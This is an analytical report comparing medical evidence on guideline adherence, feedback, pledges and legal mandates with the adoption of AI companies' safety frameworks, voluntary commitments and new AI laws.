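*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested a much more general document, the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional association for computing. The researchers gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 ethical dilemmas from software work, and showed some of them the code first. They found no evidence that the code affected participants' decisions.

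The experiments can't show that specific prompts work and general principles don't, because they involved different tasks and neither compared a specific document with a vague one on the same subject. Nahar and colleagues' trial of stories about harm can't show this either, because it changed motivation and not the wording of any rule. Researchers could fairly easily run an experiment like Shekelle's by giving developers one of the two versions of the pausing commitment, showing them a set of test results and asking what they would do.

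### Do precise rules age badly?

The main objection to precise rules is that they soon go out of date and encourage people to follow the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose. *What is the significance of guidelines in the primary care setting?*, a survey of 3,098 German GPs, found a related concern that guidelines might restrict their freedom to choose treatments, though the GPs also wanted guidelines that were easy to implement. *How can we improve guideline use?* describes a Canadian survey of 756 physicians, who were more inclined to use recommendations they could adapt to local circumstances.

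These preferences are compatible with clear wording. A guideline can specify exactly when a doctor should use judgment, and one AGREE-REX criterion is whether it distinguishes advice that doctors should tailor to the patient from advice that leaves less room for tailoring. For example, "Offer the vaccine at every infant check-up unless the child has a fever" allows a specific exception, while "Vaccinate as appropriate" could excuse almost anything.

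Guidance going out of date is a more serious problem for AI. xAI's draft framework contained numerical thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded them on tests of hacking ability within months, and the company dropped them from the final version. The thresholds may have become obsolete, or they may have worked as intended by showing that the model had reached the level of ability they were meant to detect. Without an explanation from the company, outsiders can't tell which.

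But some parts of a rule go out of date faster than others. In the rewritten commitment, the trigger depends on the technology and may need revising with each new generation of models. The actor, the deadline and the record don't depend on it, so a company could keep them for years. It could put the trigger in an annex with a fixed review date, and keep applying the existing trigger until it had published a replacement with reasons.

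It is harder to prevent a company from following the wording of the rule while defeating its purpose. If the trigger is a 20% improvement, a company could release a model that scores 19%, choose testers who are bad at getting the most out of the model, or skip the test. None of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had run a trial of this kind on its flagship model, so the rewritten rule would not have required any of them to pause. The commitment therefore needs a second sentence that requires the test before any release and counts a missing or unreliable result as reaching the trigger.

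## Which kinds of support and feedback change practice?

Training, reminders, feedback and leaflets can all increase how often clinicians follow guidance, but usually by only a few percentage points. No strategy is clearly the best, and using several together is not reliably better than using one. Feedback seems to work best when people have plenty of room to improve and receive specific advice on how to do so. Public scorecards of AI companies meet some of the conditions for good feedback, but there is no good evidence that any company has changed because of one.

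### How much each strategy achieves

The best figures come from reviews that combine many trials. Several are by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. If clinicians who received support followed a recommendation for 45% of patients, and those who didn't receive it followed the recommendation for 40%, the gain is 5 percentage points.

| Strategy | Studies reviewed | Typical gain | Middle half of results |
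|---|---|---|---|
| Printed materials | 84 (32 randomised) | 4 points | 1 to 9 |
| Educational meetings | 81 | 6 points | 1.8 to 15.3 |
| Educational visits | 69 | 5.6 points | 3.0 to 9.0 |
| On-screen reminders and advice | 122 | 5.8 points (mean) | Not given, but the top quarter gained 10 to 62 |
| Audit and feedback | 292 | 2.7 points | 0.0 to 8.6 |
| Strategies tailored to known barriers | 79 | Not given in points | Not given in points |

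The typical gains are medians, except for on-screen reminders. *Printed educational materials* (Giguère, Zomahoun and colleagues, 2020) reviewed materials such as guidelines and journal articles and found that they probably make little or no difference to patients' health. A computerised version worked no better than paper in the one small trial that compared them. The figure for meetings is older and comes from *Knowledge translation of research findings* (2012).

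In an educational visit, a trained person visits clinicians at work to discuss a recommendation. The figure in the table is from *Educational outreach visits* (2007). *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* (Rome, Dancel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 118 later studies of visits about prescribing. In the 36 most reliable studies, the median gain was 4.0 points, and the middle half of results ranged from 0.3 to 11.3.

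Readers can't use the table to rank the strategies, because the trials addressed different problems and had different starting levels of adherence. Eight of the older trials compared visits directly with another strategy, usually feedback, and visits seemed slightly better.

Audit and feedback means measuring practice against a standard and reporting the result to those measured. *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025) gives a median gain of 2.7 points but a mean of 6.2. The mean gives more weight to larger trials, and a minority of very successful programmes probably also raised it. At least a quarter of the results showed no gain. Most programmes also included some education, so these figures don't isolate the effect of feedback. More trials have not changed this finding much. According to *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?*, three earlier Cochrane reviews over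 ten years all concluded that feedback usually brings small but potentially important improvements.

Tailored strategies are the most relevant to the earlier sections on barriers because researchers first identify what stops clinicians from following a recommendation, then choose a strategy to address it. A 2015 Cochrane review included 32 trials of this approach, and its replacement, *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice* (2026), includes 79. Both concluded that tailoring probably helps slightly.

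The new review reports odds ratios, which compare the odds of following a recommendation with and without the strategy. Tailored strategies had a ratio of 1.34 against no strategy, enough to raise clinicians' adherence from 50% to about 57%. Against strategies that were not tailored, the ratio was 1.49. Tailoring should show a larger benefit against no strategy than against another strategy, but the two ratios come from different trials and their margins of error overlap.

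Tailoring should easily beat a generic campaign if researchers can find the real barrier and remove it, but perhaps they often can't. Many diagnoses of barriers rely on what clinicians say, and the Dutch GPs who complained of pressure from patients with red eye mostly followed the advice anyway.

### Why the gains are small

One reason is that people ignore the support. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, reviewed how often clinicians used on-screen advice when they had it. Clinicians used it 34.2% of the time on average, according to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist, but only about one in eight otherwise suitable studies reported how often it was used. If advice raised adherence by 17 percentage points whenever clinicians used it, but they used it a third of the time, the average gain would be just under 6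 points.

Most strategies also leave some barriers in place, such as lack of time. The comparison group often improves too, because its members read the same journals and treat patients who have seen the same news.

A gain of a few percentage points can still be valuable, depending on the starting rate. If a recommendation applies to 1,000 patients, a gain of 6 points means that 60 more of them get the recommended care. With a starting rate of 20%, the number who miss out falls from 800 to 740. With a starting rate of 90%, it falls from 100 to 40, a reduction of more than half.

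However, large gains are harder when adherence is already high. Ivers and colleagues also express the effect of feedback as an odds ratio of 1.47. If that ratio held at every starting level, feedback would raise adherence from 20% to about 27%, but from 90% to only 93%.

In *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) point out that only 39.4% of patients in the typical comparison group received the recommended care. On-screen advice would raise that to about 45%, still leaving out most patients. They consider a gain of this size worthwhile for something like vaccination, where a small increase prevents a lot of illness across a population. But in the 30 trials that reported outcomes such as controlled blood pressure, the share of patients who reached the target rose by a median of only 0.3 percentage points.

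If hospitals tested 26% of their AI tools instead of 20%, they might catch several bad ones, and patients would benefit. The same increase would help much less with frontier models, because a single untested one could cause a disaster.

### Is it better to combine strategies?

The evidence is mixed on whether using several strategies at once works better than using one, even though most recommendations face several barriers. *Achieving change in primary care*, an overview of 91 reviews, found that single strategies aimed at professionals improved practice by 2 to 9 points, and that combinations were not necessarily better. Reviews have mostly found no relationship between the number of components and the size of the effect.

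Some newer results are more favorable to combining strategies. In the trials that Ivers and colleagues reviewed, feedback had larger effects when it was combined with more strategies. Rome and colleagues found that 26 of 38 prescribing outcomes improved significantly when visits were combined with another strategy, such as feedback, compared with 10 of 29 for visits alone. The median gains were 5.4 and 1.6 points, but that difference could easily be due to chance. None of these comparisons shows that the added strategies caused the larger effects, because programmes with more components may also have had more money or keener staff.

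A Dutch trial on low back pain shows that a programme can fail even when it offers many kinds of support. The national guideline advises GPs to avoid unnecessary scans and specialist referrals, and to ask about psychological, social and work-related problems that could slow recovery. *Effectiveness of a multifaceted implementation strategy compared to usual care* (Suman, Schaafsma and colleagues, 2018) tested a programme that gave GPs in Amsterdam joint training with physiotherapists and occupational physicians, educational materials, a website and online forums. Patients got videos, exercises and information. The researchers then examined the records of 5,130 patient contacts at 25 practices.

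| Share of contacts | Programme, before | Programme, after | Usual care, before | Usual care, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referred to a specialist | 12% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| Sent for a scan or X-ray | 14% | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| Psychological or social risks considered | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Work-related risks considered | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

The only statistically significant difference was in referrals to neurologists, which fell from 7% to 4% with the programme and stayed at 4% without it. Suman and colleagues concluded that the programme did not improve adherence and advised against using it widely.

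The researchers suggest that these GPs already made few referrals, which left little room for improvement. That can't explain the last two rows, where GPs had much more room to improve and didn't, though some may have asked about stress or work without writing it down. Five of the 24 GPs in the programme group had not attended the training, and the follow-up covered only the first three months. The evaluation was also weaker than planned, because the researchers could not use their original trial design and had to compare the two groups over different months of the year. Still, most of the programme's components, including a website, supplied information, which would not have helped if the GPs mainly lacked time to discuss a patient's job.

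### How feedback works

Brown, Gude and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Performance Feedback Intervention Theory (CP-FIT)*, tried to explain why feedback succeeds in some places and fails in others. They drew on 65 papers, mostly based on interviews with clinicians and managers, and described a cycle that can stop at any step. Here it is for a practice that prescribes too many antibiotics for red eye:

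1. Someone chooses a standard, such as no antibiotics for mild infections without alarming symptoms.
2. Someone collects the practice's records and calculates how often it met the standard.
3. The practice receives the result.
4. The GPs read the report and understand it.
5. They accept it as fair, perhaps after checking the records behind it.
6. They decide to change something.
7. They make the change.
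8. Prescribing improves, and the measurement starts again.

Feedback often fails because recipients don't accept it. One Californian physician received a report listing 32 diabetic patients with missing or poor test results, checked the first two pages and found six errors. Doctors who accept a bad result may still respond ineffectively. In a Canadian study, they usually resolved to try harder at each visit, although a system for contacting patients due for a check would probably have achieved more.

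Feedback can also do harm. Some clinicians improved their scores by manipulating data or changing which patients counted, and others neglected medical conditions that nobody was measuring. Brown and colleagues list 42 conditions for success in which they have high confidence, but that confidence is based on what people said about feedback, not on trials that varied one condition at a time.

### When feedback works best

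According to the summary in *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*, the previous Cochrane review, of 140 trials, suggested that feedback had larger effects when performance was low to begin with, when a supervisor or colleague delivered it more than once, both in writing and in person, and when it included explicit targets and an action plan.

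Ivers and colleagues confirmed most of this list with twice as many trials. Low starting performance, action plans and a local champion the recipient already knew were all associated with larger effects. So were measuring individuals instead of teams and comparing them with the best performers or a benchmark. Comparing them with the average made no clear difference, perhaps because half of the recipients learn that they are already above it.

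Contrary to expectations, programmes that repeated their feedback had smaller effects. This may be because clinicians stop reading the reports, or because organisers keep repeating feedback on problems that are hard to fix. All these findings come from comparing trials that also differed in other ways, so repetition itself may not have reduced the effects.

Roos-Blom, Gude and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of audit and feedback with action implementation toolbox*, directly tested help with action plans in 21 Dutch intensive care units. Every unit got an online dashboard showing how well it managed patients' pain, and a blank template for planning improvements. Ten randomly chosen units also got a toolbox of likely barriers, suggested actions and supporting materials. The trial's protocol, *Electronic audit and feedback intervention with action implementation toolbox*, explains that feedback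 should help staff form an intention to improve, and the toolbox should help them carry it out.

Over six months, the share of patient shifts with adequate pain management rose by 14.8 points in the units with the toolbox and by 4.8 points in the units without it. The difference was large but only just statistically significant. The units with the toolbox also started lower (59.8% against 69.3%), and both groups finished at about 74%, so the toolbox's effect may be smaller than that difference. Staff measured pain more often, but the share of patients with acceptable pain scores hardly changed.

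### Do scorecards of AI companies work as feedback?

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year and gives each company a list of recommendations, so the index is partly a form of feedback. It meets some of the conditions for effective feedback better than others.

| Condition | How the index compares |
|---|---|
| Low starting performance | Met: no company got an overall grade above C+ |
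| Comparison with the best performers | Met: companies can see how rivals did in each area |
| Trusted source | Partly met: the reviewers are independent experts, but the publisher campaigns on AI risk and is an outsider to the companies |
| Data on the individual recipient | Mostly unmet: the grades are for whole companies, not the people who run tests or approve releases |
| Target and action plan | Partly met: the recommendations name changes, but set no deadlines and seldom say who should act |
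| Repetition | Met, though its value is uncertain |

Some of the recommendations are specific enough to act on. The index advises OpenAI, for example, to assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff use it widely, and to end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. Others are much vaguer, such as the advice that xAI "engage with existential safety".

Scorecards for AI companies are also public, unlike most medical feedback. Clinicians in the studies that Brown and colleagues reviewed were more likely to accept feedback that seemed meant to help them, and some regarded public reporting as a punishment. An AI company may react the same way, or it may improve whatever earns points with the least effort, such as by publishing a whistleblowing policy. But a scorecard could still influence a company that rejects its grade, because customers, investors and legislators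 can see it and might put pressure on the company.

The grades show little sign of improvement. Eight companies appeared in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. One got a higher overall grade the second time, three got the same grade and four a lower one. This doesn't show that the index failed, because the index had added two indicators, on military use and safety incidents, and companies might have done worse without it. Several companies published fuller safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute notes that they did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU.

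Researchers could learn more from the index's recommendations than from its grades. They could check whether companies act on advice addressed to them more often than on similar advice that the index gave only to a competitor. If companies act on both kinds of advice equally often, the index probably had little influence.

### What this predicts for playbooks and training

Organisations that issue AI safety frameworks often add supporting materials. NIST, for example, publishes a playbook of suggested actions for its AI Risk Management Framework. A playbook is closest to the printed materials in the medical trials, so the best guess is that it would raise adherence by about 4 points. An interactive website might do no better, and training might add about 6 points. These guesses are rough because AI staff may need the knowledge more than doctors do but may have less power to act on it.

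Unlike an ordinary playbook, the Dutch toolbox appeared beside each unit's own results and had space for staff to assign each action to someone and set a deadline. An organisation could do the same by showing staff which of its AI systems lack a test and offering a ready-made protocol for each.

Building the advice into the software that staff use to release a system may also help. Kwan and colleagues found that on-screen advice improved practice by 4.8 points more when clinicians had to record a reason for not following it, and by 4.4 points more when they could carry out the recommended action from the same screen. These features did not explain most of the variation between trials, so they are promising but unproven. In an AI company, the release screen could let an engineer start a missing test with one click and require a written reason for going ahead without it.

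None of this is likely to help much if the main barrier is authority or competition. The overview of 91 reviews also found little evidence on strategies aimed at whole organisations.

### A trial among hospitals

Hospitals would be a good place to test these predictions, because thousands of them use AI and many don't test it consistently. Researchers could randomly assign them to three groups:

- The first gets a playbook on testing and monitoring AI.
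- The second gets the playbook and a report every three months, showing what share of its AI systems it has tested and how that compares with the best tenth of hospitals.
- The third gets both of these and a toolbox with test protocols, solutions to common barriers, and a plan that names a person and a deadline for each action.

Hospitals that share an AI committee would need to be in the same group, or the toolbox would spread to hospitals not meant to have it.

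The main outcome would be the share of a hospital's AI systems that staff had tested for accuracy and bias on local patients in the past year. Auditors who didn't know which group a hospital was in would list its systems from purchasing and IT records, so a hospital couldn't improve its score by leaving some out. They would also judge the quality of a sample of tests and record whether any result led the hospital to change, delay or withdraw a system. Without these checks, the trial could repeat the Dutch result of more measurement with no benefit to patients. A final check a year after the reports stopped would show whether hospitals had kept testing.

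Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose each hospital has ten AI systems, hospitals test half of them on average at the start, and 30% of the variation in testing is between hospitals. The trial would need about 140 hospitals per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 10 percentage points. If only 10% of the variation were between hospitals, about 75 per group would be enough. Detecting a gain of 5 points, which is closer to the medical average, would take about 580 per group if 30% of the variation were between hospitals. Measuring every hospital beforehand and adjusting for its starting point would reduce these numbers.

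The medical evidence suggests that the reports would add 3 to 6 points to the effect of the playbook, and that the toolbox would add more. The gains should be largest in hospitals that start with little testing, and smallest where testers can't delay a system's use. Before the trial begins, researchers should therefore record who has that power. If the toolbox failed even in hospitals that did little testing and let testers delay a system's use, the medical evidence would be a poor guide to getting AI frameworks used.

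There are too few frontier developers for a trial like this. One of them could randomly assign its product teams to different kinds of support, but the same executives would still decide what every team released.

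## Do public pledges or legal mandates produce real adoption?

Legal mandates have a somewhat better record than public pledges, but a mandate that nobody checks can achieve as little as a pledge. Most of what English companies promised under a large public health pledge in the 2010s was probably already under way. After New York State required hospitals to follow protocols for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, deaths fell faster there than in comparable states. New York City required employers to publish audits of their hiring software, but few did. Pledges and laws for frontier AI are too recent to have much of a record, so these older cases are the best guide.

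### A pledge that changed little

In 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in England. Companies, charities and public bodies could sign pledges on alcohol, food, physical activity and health at work, then report each year on their progress. The health secretary, Andrew Lansley, said this approach could achieve more than legislation, faster and at lower cost. The Deal attracted many endorsements, with 776 partners by May 2017.

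*The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018) combines several evaluations of what the partners then did. The Deal may have prompted 26% of the reported actions on food, 15% on physical activity, 11% on alcohol and 7% on health at work. Most of the rest appeared to be under way already. One participant admitted that the organisation's pledges "were ones we were already delivering".

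These percentages are rough, because the partners' reports varied in detail and nobody had measured a baseline before the Deal began. A pledge might also stop a company from dropping something it had already started, which this method would miss. But the estimates would have to be badly wrong for the Deal to have prompted most of the activity.

Companies had a large say in what they promised. Industry representatives held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw the Deal, and 11 of the 15 on its alcohol network. Partners mostly preferred to give consumers information, although there is better evidence for measures such as restricting marketing. *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* reports that six health organisations refused to sign the alcohol pledges, partly because it was unclear what would happen to companies that broke them.

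Some food companies said they would have preferred regulation, because their rivals could stay out of the Deal and gain an advantage. The two AI companies that skip their safety tests for fear of losing customers to each other face the same problem.

Salt is a better comparison, because the Responsibility Deal replaced an earlier programme that was also voluntary. From 2003 to 2010 the Food Standards Agency, a government regulator, ran a campaign to reduce salt in food. It set targets for 85 types of food and tracked the nation's salt intake with urine tests, while ministers threatened to legislate if companies didn't cooperate. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"* reports that salt levels fell by 57% in breakfast cereals and 25% in sweet biscuits between 2004 and 2011. Under the Deal, the industry set its own later targets.

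| Average yearly fall in daily salt intake | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's programme, 2003–2010 | 0.20 g | 0.12 g |
| Responsibility Deal, 2011–2014 | 0.11 g | 0.07 g |

Progress slowed by more than 40% for both sexes. If the earlier decline would otherwise have continued, the slowdown caused about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease in England by 2018. That estimate is highly uncertain, because food companies may have made the easiest cuts first, and the main figures for the later period come from only two surveys. Still, both programmes were voluntary, so legal force can't explain the difference between them. The earlier one had independent targets, independent measurement and a threat behind it.

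### A checklist that nobody checked

Scientific journals have tried both endorsement and compulsion. More than 600 journals endorse CONSORT, a checklist of what researchers should include when they report a randomised trial. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reporting was more complete in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in those that didn't on 25 of 27 measures, though the difference was statistically significant on only five. For example, trial reports in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to include a proper explanation of how the researchers had kept each patient's treatment group secret until the patient had enrolled.

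Endorsement may not explain this result, because better-run journals may be more willing to endorse CONSORT and none of the evaluations randomly assigned journals to endorse it. Three of the five reviewers were also CONSORT Group executives, and a fourth was on its staff. The reviewers still concluded that reporting remained inadequate and that journals were sending authors an unclear message.

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested a stricter policy, based on the ARRIVE guidelines, which do for animal research roughly what CONSORT does for clinical trials. The trial randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* into two groups. The journal handled one group as usual. It told authors in the other group that they had to complete an ARRIVE checklist, stating where in the manuscript they had covered each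 item, before it would send the paper for review.

The journal eventually accepted 672 of the papers, and trained reviewers who didn't know which group each was in scored them against the guidelines.

| | Usual process | Checklist required |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that met every item | 0 of 340 | 0 of 332 |
| Items met by the median paper | 36.8% | 39.5% |
| Papers that described the animals' living conditions | 52.1% | 74.1% |
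| Median days in the editorial office | 6 | 9 |

Only one of the 38 items, living conditions, improved significantly, even though about 91% of authors in the second group returned a checklist. Most authors submitted the form without doing much more of what it covered.

The journal didn't strictly enforce the requirement. It never compared the checklists with the manuscripts, and it let papers go ahead if authors ignored two requests. Hair and colleagues cite evidence that reporting did improve at ten *Nature* journals after a checklist became compulsory at first revision. Authors may take the requirement more seriously at that stage because they are closer to publication, but the journals weren't randomly assigned, so something else may explain the improvement.

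A government that collects AI companies' safety frameworks but never compares them with the companies' test records is in much the same position as *PLOS ONE*. It could get most companies to publish frameworks and still learn almost nothing about their testing.

### New York's sepsis rules

Patients with sepsis need antibiotics quickly, and many don't get them in time. In 2013 New York State introduced rules named after Rory, a 12-year-old boy who had died of sepsis. Every acute care hospital had to write and use a protocol for recognising and treating sepsis that included antibiotics within three hours and, for patients with signs of poor blood flow, fluids within six. Hospitals also had to train their staff and report to the state how often they followed the protocol and what happened to patients.

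*Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality Among Adults* (Kahn, Davis and colleagues, 2019) compared New York, which mandated sepsis protocols, with Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which had no such mandate at the time. It used records of just over a million hospital admissions from 2011 to 2015.

| Patients who died in hospital within 30 days | Before the rules | After the rules | Change |
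|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 26.3% | 22.0% | −4.3 points |
| Four comparison states | 22.0% | 19.1% | −2.9 points |

On these raw figures, mortality fell 1.4 points more in New York than in the other states. After adjusting for patient and hospital differences and for earlier trends, Kahn and colleagues estimated a larger benefit. By the summer of 2015, mortality in New York was 3.2 points lower than expected, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 5.4 points.

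The adjusted figure is larger partly because New York had been improving more slowly than the other states before 2013, and the calculation assumes this would have continued. That assumption is reasonable but can't be confirmed. When Kahn and colleagues compared New York only with states that had similar earlier trends, they got a similar estimate, but with fewer patients it was no longer statistically significant. New York also started with higher mortality, so it had more room to improve. A state that already has good sepsis care might gain much less from the same rules.

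The study also doesn't show how the rules saved lives, if they did. Hospitals' own reports suggest that more patients got the required care. *Decoding Sepsis* cites figures showing that compliance with the three-hour treatments rose from 53.4% to 64.7% over 27 months. That 11-point gain is larger than the typical gain from training or feedback, but there was no comparison group. Even with a legal duty in force, more than a third of patients didn't get all the required treatments.

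Kahn and colleagues also looked for harm. They found no significant change in intensive care use, and a bowel infection that antibiotics can cause became less common. The use of central lines (tubes placed in a large vein) rose relative to the other states, but it is unclear whether this was good for patients. An editor's note quoted by HCPLive warned that hospitals might comply by taking staff and money from other critical care.

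A federal measure introduced in late 2015 had less success. It asked hospitals nationwide to report how often they gave a similar set of treatments. In 2017, 87% of hospitals reported, but the average hospital gave the full set of treatments to only 49% of patients, according to figures cited in *State-level hospital compliance with and performance in the Centers for Medicaid* (Kempker, Kramer and colleagues, 2019).

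*Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* covered 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals, from two years before the sepsis measure took effect to two years after. Hospitals immediately ordered more blood tests for lactate, a sign of severe sepsis, and this was apparently the easiest step to change. But broad-spectrum antibiotic use continued on its existing trend, and the share of patients who died or went to a hospice did not improve.

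New York may have done better because it required protocols and training as well as data. But the two studies used different methods and patients, so this explanation is only plausible.

### A mandate that employers could avoid

New York City's Local Law 144 is a closer precedent for AI. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates have had to get an independent audit for bias by sex and race, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

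In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

Nobody outside these companies can tell whether the true rate of compliance is much higher. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't count. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The same problem arises when the AI company reaches 100% adherence by calling two of its releases minor updates.

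New York City made little effort to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city relied largely on complaints and received only two in about two years, which isn't surprising because rejected job candidates seldom know that software was involved.

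### The AI pledges of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses its other title, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document has four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and board scrutiny, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

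The companies promise to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They also promise to give the staff responsible for oversight enough power to stop models from hacking other systems, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. An independent committee of each company's board is to review progress. The government announced no means of enforcement, and President Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

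The promise about staff addresses a real barrier. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But "enough power" could mean a veto over releases or a monthly meeting with an executive.

The accord now has some deadlines, which the Responsibility Deal's critics would have welcomed. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether each company has appointed an auditor. An appointment would be good evidence of adoption, but little evidence of adherence until the auditor had examined some releases.

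All six signatories had published a frontier safety framework before they signed, so a company could probably present some existing controls as new. Somebody should record what each company had in place on 29 September 2026, because without a baseline in England, it was hard to tell how much of what companies did under the Responsibility Deal they were doing already.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, with ten companies and six countries among its signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The call shares most of the Responsibility Deal's weaknesses, and "where appropriate" makes the testing promise nearly impossible to break.

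Even a good outside test may not change what a company does. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026) that evaluations also need measurement standards, a way to report failures to outsiders and a duty to fix them. Without these, she said, evaluations risk becoming "a checkbox exercise". The ARRIVE trial suggests that her concern is justified.

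### What the AI laws require

Three American states and the European Union have gone further and made some safety practices compulsory for the largest developers.

| Law | Main duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a frontier safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | The state's emergency services office receives incident reports, and the attorney general can sue |
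| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | A new state office oversees developers, and the attorney general can sue |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Outside auditors, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | For the most capable models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | The European Commission's AI Office, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |

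The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines a pledge with a mandate. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way. The Responsibility Deal gave companies no comparable reason to sign, because those that stayed out had no duty to meet.

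California's law also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading claims about how they are carrying out their frameworks, so a misleading endorsement can break the law. Under a voluntary pledge, a company that exaggerates its testing risks only embarrassment.

The maximum fines differ widely. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. Its main duties apply only to developers with revenues above $500 million, so a single fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

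Suppose a thorough safety test would delay a release and cost a developer $50 million in lost sales. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter it from skipping the test, even if the state were certain to find out. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, so running the test would make financial sense if the developer thought the chance of paying the fine was more than one in six. Bad publicity and lawsuits would add to the cost of skipping the test in both cases, and may well matter more than the fine in California.

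It is too early to tell whether regulators will use these laws. California's is less than a year old, the EU's enforcement powers are about four months old, and the laws in New York and Illinois have yet to take effect. Private lawsuits may move faster. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, in which the plaintiffs allege that the company broke a California computer fraud law. Such a case can punish a company after an incident, but it doesn't show whether other companies are following their frameworks.

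### Is it the law that makes the difference?

None of these evaluations compared a pledge with a mandate for the same practice, and the cases differ in many ways besides legal status. But some of the most useful contrasts are between schemes with similar legal status. Salt intake fell faster under one voluntary programme than under the one that followed. New York's sepsis rules seem to have saved lives, while the federal measure led to more blood tests. In each pair, the more successful scheme made more specific demands or backed them with more than a request for reports.

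New York's sepsis rules are also stricter about content than the American AI laws. Each hospital wrote its own protocol, much as each developer writes its own framework, but the state decided which treatments the protocol had to include and how quickly patients should get them. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover and lets the developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards. Under similar rules, a hospital could have set its own deadline for giving antibiotics, however late.

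A law, unlike a pledge, can reach companies that would rather not take part. Mistral and Zhipu promised at Seoul to publish frontier frameworks but still hadn't by June 2026, and the pledge gave nobody the power to make them. Under a law, a careful company also knows that its rivals face the same costs, which is why some British food companies wanted one. The ability to reach unwilling companies is a strong argument for a law on frontier AI, because one careless developer could do great harm however well the others behave.

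The usual objection to mandates is that they produce paperwork, and there is good evidence for this, including the unread ARRIVE checklists and the federal sepsis measure. But documents can be useful if somebody reads them. Wright and colleagues could count audits only because the city had told employers to publish them, and the Comptroller could then show that officials were missing violations. A better-funded regulator could use the same documents to enforce the law. The objection is therefore a better argument for inspection than for relying on pledges, which also produce paperwork. Companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments could document only about half of what outside researchers looked for.

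Another defence of pledges is that they make later laws easier to write and follow. Companies had already been writing frontier frameworks since Seoul when California made them compulsory, so legislators didn't have to invent the idea and developers had some practice. The accord may also become binding, since Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering it.

A pledge can also delay a law. Knai and colleagues found that some companies had joined the Responsibility Deal partly to stave off regulation. Duball describes the White House accord as a stopgap while Congress is deadlocked and Trump opposes federal legislation. The salt programme suggests how a government can tell whether a pledge is working. Its targets had dates, the regulator measured progress itself, and ministers had said what they might do if companies missed the targets. Without those features, a government has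 no agreed point at which to decide that a pledge has failed.

The effect of the AI laws will be harder to measure than the effect of the sepsis rules. Kahn and colleagues could compare New York's hospitals with Florida's, but a developer that tests a model to satisfy California's law releases the same model in Florida. The best evidence may come from Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028. If the health evidence is a good guide, nearly every developer covered by these laws will have published a framework by then, and the first auditors will find that many of the promised tests were late, incomplete or missing. If they instead find that companies were already following their frameworks closely before the audits began, then publication and the threat of a modest fine were enough, and AI developers are easier to govern than hospitals.

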